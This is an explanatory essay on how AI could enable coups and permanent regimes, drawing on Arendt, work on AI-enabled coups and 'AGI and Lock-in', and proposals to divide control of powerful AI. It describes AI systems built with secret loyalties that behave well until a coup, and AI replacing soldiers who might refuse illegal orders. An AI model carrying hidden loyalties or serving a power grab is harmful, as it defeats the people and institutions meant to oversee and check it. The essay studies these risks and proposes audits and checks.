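Even rulers who have no wish to give up coercion need other people to carry it out. In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that no government has ever depended on violence alone. Even a tyrant needs police and informers, and his weapons are useless if the people holding them stop obeying. This is how a crowd with few weapons can bring down a heavily armed government. Arendt thought only robot soldiers could end a ruler's dependence on other people, by letting one man destroy anyone he chose at the push of a button.

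In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Such refusals do not always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government found other commanders who would.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 99% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, ten will refuse on average, and the chance that nobody refuses is only 0.004%. A few refusals might not stop the coup, but they could alert others. If the soldiers were replaced with 1,000 copies of one AI system that also had a 99% chance of obeying, the copies would probably all make the same decision, so the chance that none refused would be about 99%. *Liberty by Design* makes a similar point about automated offices, which would have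 no employees to refuse illegal work or tell the public about it.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later bought. A few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or attack computer networks.

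Secret loyalties are especially worrying because an AI system that has them could behave perfectly until the day of the coup. *Here Are The Pathways* recommends auditing systems for them. Davidson and his co-authors also recommend that governments and companies require AI to obey the law, and that they share access to powerful systems more widely. The copies in the example could then be an advantage, because if an AI reliably refused illegal orders, all its copies would too.

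Someone outside politics could also use AI to become a dictator. Andy Hall writes in an essay on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that in 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, worried that Elon Musk could become a dictator if he controlled the company that controlled artificial general intelligence. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that even in a democracy, whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat the army and ignore Congress. That conclusion depends on one group having a very large lead, because the group could not count on defeating opponents with comparable systems.

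AI might also weaken governments. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, warn of a "despotic Leviathan", a state that watches and controls everyone, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority to private groups with powerful AI. In the second case, the danger would be that too many people have the means to use force.

### How a regime could last for millions of years

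Past dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, his followers turned on him or a foreign army invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) how AI could remove these causes, even if it isn't superintelligent.

The founders would first have to record their goals, which could be almost anything, such as democratic government, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for one religion. Later judges may reinterpret a written constitution. An AI system could instead preserve a detailed understanding of the founders' goals and apply it to cases they never considered. If it became possible to copy a human mind into a computer, the regime could even consult copies of the founders long after their deaths.

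Next, the regime would have to prevent those records from being lost or changed. Computers can detect and correct errors by comparing copies. Suppose the regime keeps copies at ten sites, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed every year, and rebuilds any site it loses. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. Over a million years, the chance is about one in 100 trillion. This calculation assumes that the sites' risks are independent, so no single disaster or enemy could destroy them all at once.

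The regime would also need AI systems that stayed loyal. Today's systems are not reliable enough, but Finnveden and his co-authors think developers could eventually test and understand AI better than anyone can test and understand people. Systems might still change their goals as they learned. For important decisions, the regime could therefore use fresh copies, which had not had a chance to change, or ask several systems and follow the majority. If each of five systems independently had a 1% chance of having changed its goals, there would be about a one in 100,000 chance that at least three had changed.

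Finally, the regime would need to have no rivals. If it began with overwhelming military and economic strength, it could produce more loyal AI systems than any opponent and keep everyone else under surveillance. It would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a comparable power or escaping into space. It could survive most natural disasters by spreading its copies around the world and using energy sources that didn't depend on the sun.

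Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is possible but don't say how likely it is.

Their argument challenges the premise that force cannot guarantee long-run stability, because a regime without rivals has nobody left to deter. As it made more copies of itself and spread to other planets, its annual risk of collapse might fall fast enough to give it some chance of lasting indefinitely. Stability would still not be strictly guaranteed, but it would be hard to call force futile if such a regime lasted a million years.

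The standard is still extremely high. Assuming a constant risk, the regime's chance of collapse each year could be no more than about one in 10 million for it to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Extra copies would help little if they all shared the same flaw, and no test could reveal a fault that appears only after thousands of years.

Finnveden and his co-authors raise several objections themselves. If an AI's values were mixed up with its other knowledge, learning could change them in ways that were hard to prevent. If careful moral reasoning eventually led every intelligent mind to similar conclusions, a regime could keep its original goals only by forbidding some kinds of philosophy. To be safe, it might also have to stop scientific progress, which could leave it unprepared for a new danger. And very few people might want to create something they could never change, even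 if they changed their minds.

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a single authority at the top of the world order. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) thinks an AI singleton could free humanity from war, or set off a catastrophic war between those who had one and those still trying to build one.

A regime could come to last a million years in stages, each time surviving just long enough to acquire the technology that would let it survive longer still. Forethought's *Better Futures* calls this possibility "lock-in escape velocity." It seems easier than building a permanent order at once, though each stage would give the regime's opponents another chance.

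### Dividing the power

Dividing power is a very old way to keep it from being concentrated. Hall's essay, also published as *The Enlightened Absolutists*, cites the Greek historian Polybius, who thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could check one another. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political theorist Daniel Deudney argued that people are in danger when nobody rules and when one ruler has no limits. Republics try to avoid both dangers by making the parts of government restrain each other.

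Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to superintelligence in "Bounding Superpowers" (2024). They wrote that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A constitution for such a machine would therefore have to restrain both the machine and its owners.

For example, a president, a legislature and a court could each hold a key to the most powerful AI, so that nobody could give it orders alone. The keys would have to be in place before anyone gained control of the AI, because a president who already commanded an unbeatable army could ignore the court. The keys would also be useless against an AI that could act without them.

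Giving each branch of government its own AI would make it harder for any one branch to take over. But if those systems could all do great damage, the branches would have to deter each other, and deterrence might fail. So dividing power protects people from permanent tyranny partly by keeping the political order open to change, including violent change.

### Stability, peace and freedom

A society can be stable and peaceful without being free. It is stable if its order lasts, and peaceful if its people are not fighting. To be free, its people must also be able to refuse their rulers' demands and try to replace those rulers without being punished.

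After the Tokugawa shoguns crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan had more than two centuries with hardly any war. The shoguns made regional lords leave their wives and heirs in the capital as hostages, and ordinary Japanese could be executed for leaving the country. These threats worked so well that the shoguns seldom had to fight. Their rule ended in 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived and exposed how weak they had become. A regime locked in by AI would have no foreign rivals to challenge it in this way.

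The table compares what different futures might deliver.

| Future | Stability | Peace | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence continues | Until a threat fails | Mostly, between great powers | In some countries |
| AI makes rival states very rich | Uncertain | Fewer wars over resources | In some countries |
| AI checks treaties and defence is strong | While inspectors and defences keep up | Yes, between states | Yes, if governments don't turn the monitoring on their citizens |
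| Rulers use AI to manipulate everyone | Possibly for a very long time | Yes | No, though people might feel free |
| A dictatorship locks itself in | Possibly for millions of years | Yes, once it has won | No |
| A constitution divides control of AI | While the parts stay balanced | Usually | Yes |

A permanent ruler might not be especially cruel. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* argues that a greedy superintelligence with no rivals would behave as "a rational autocrat rather than a ravager", because it would gain from whatever people produced. A farmer looks after his cows for the same reason. But this incentive protects people only while their work is worth something to the superintelligence.

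People could also try to lock in a good order. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive. But if AI enforced today's constitution for ever, later generations could not vote to change it, even to correct a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. *Better Futures* proposes making commitments explicitly temporary. For instance, a treaty on the use of AI could expire after 20 years unless its signatories renewed it.
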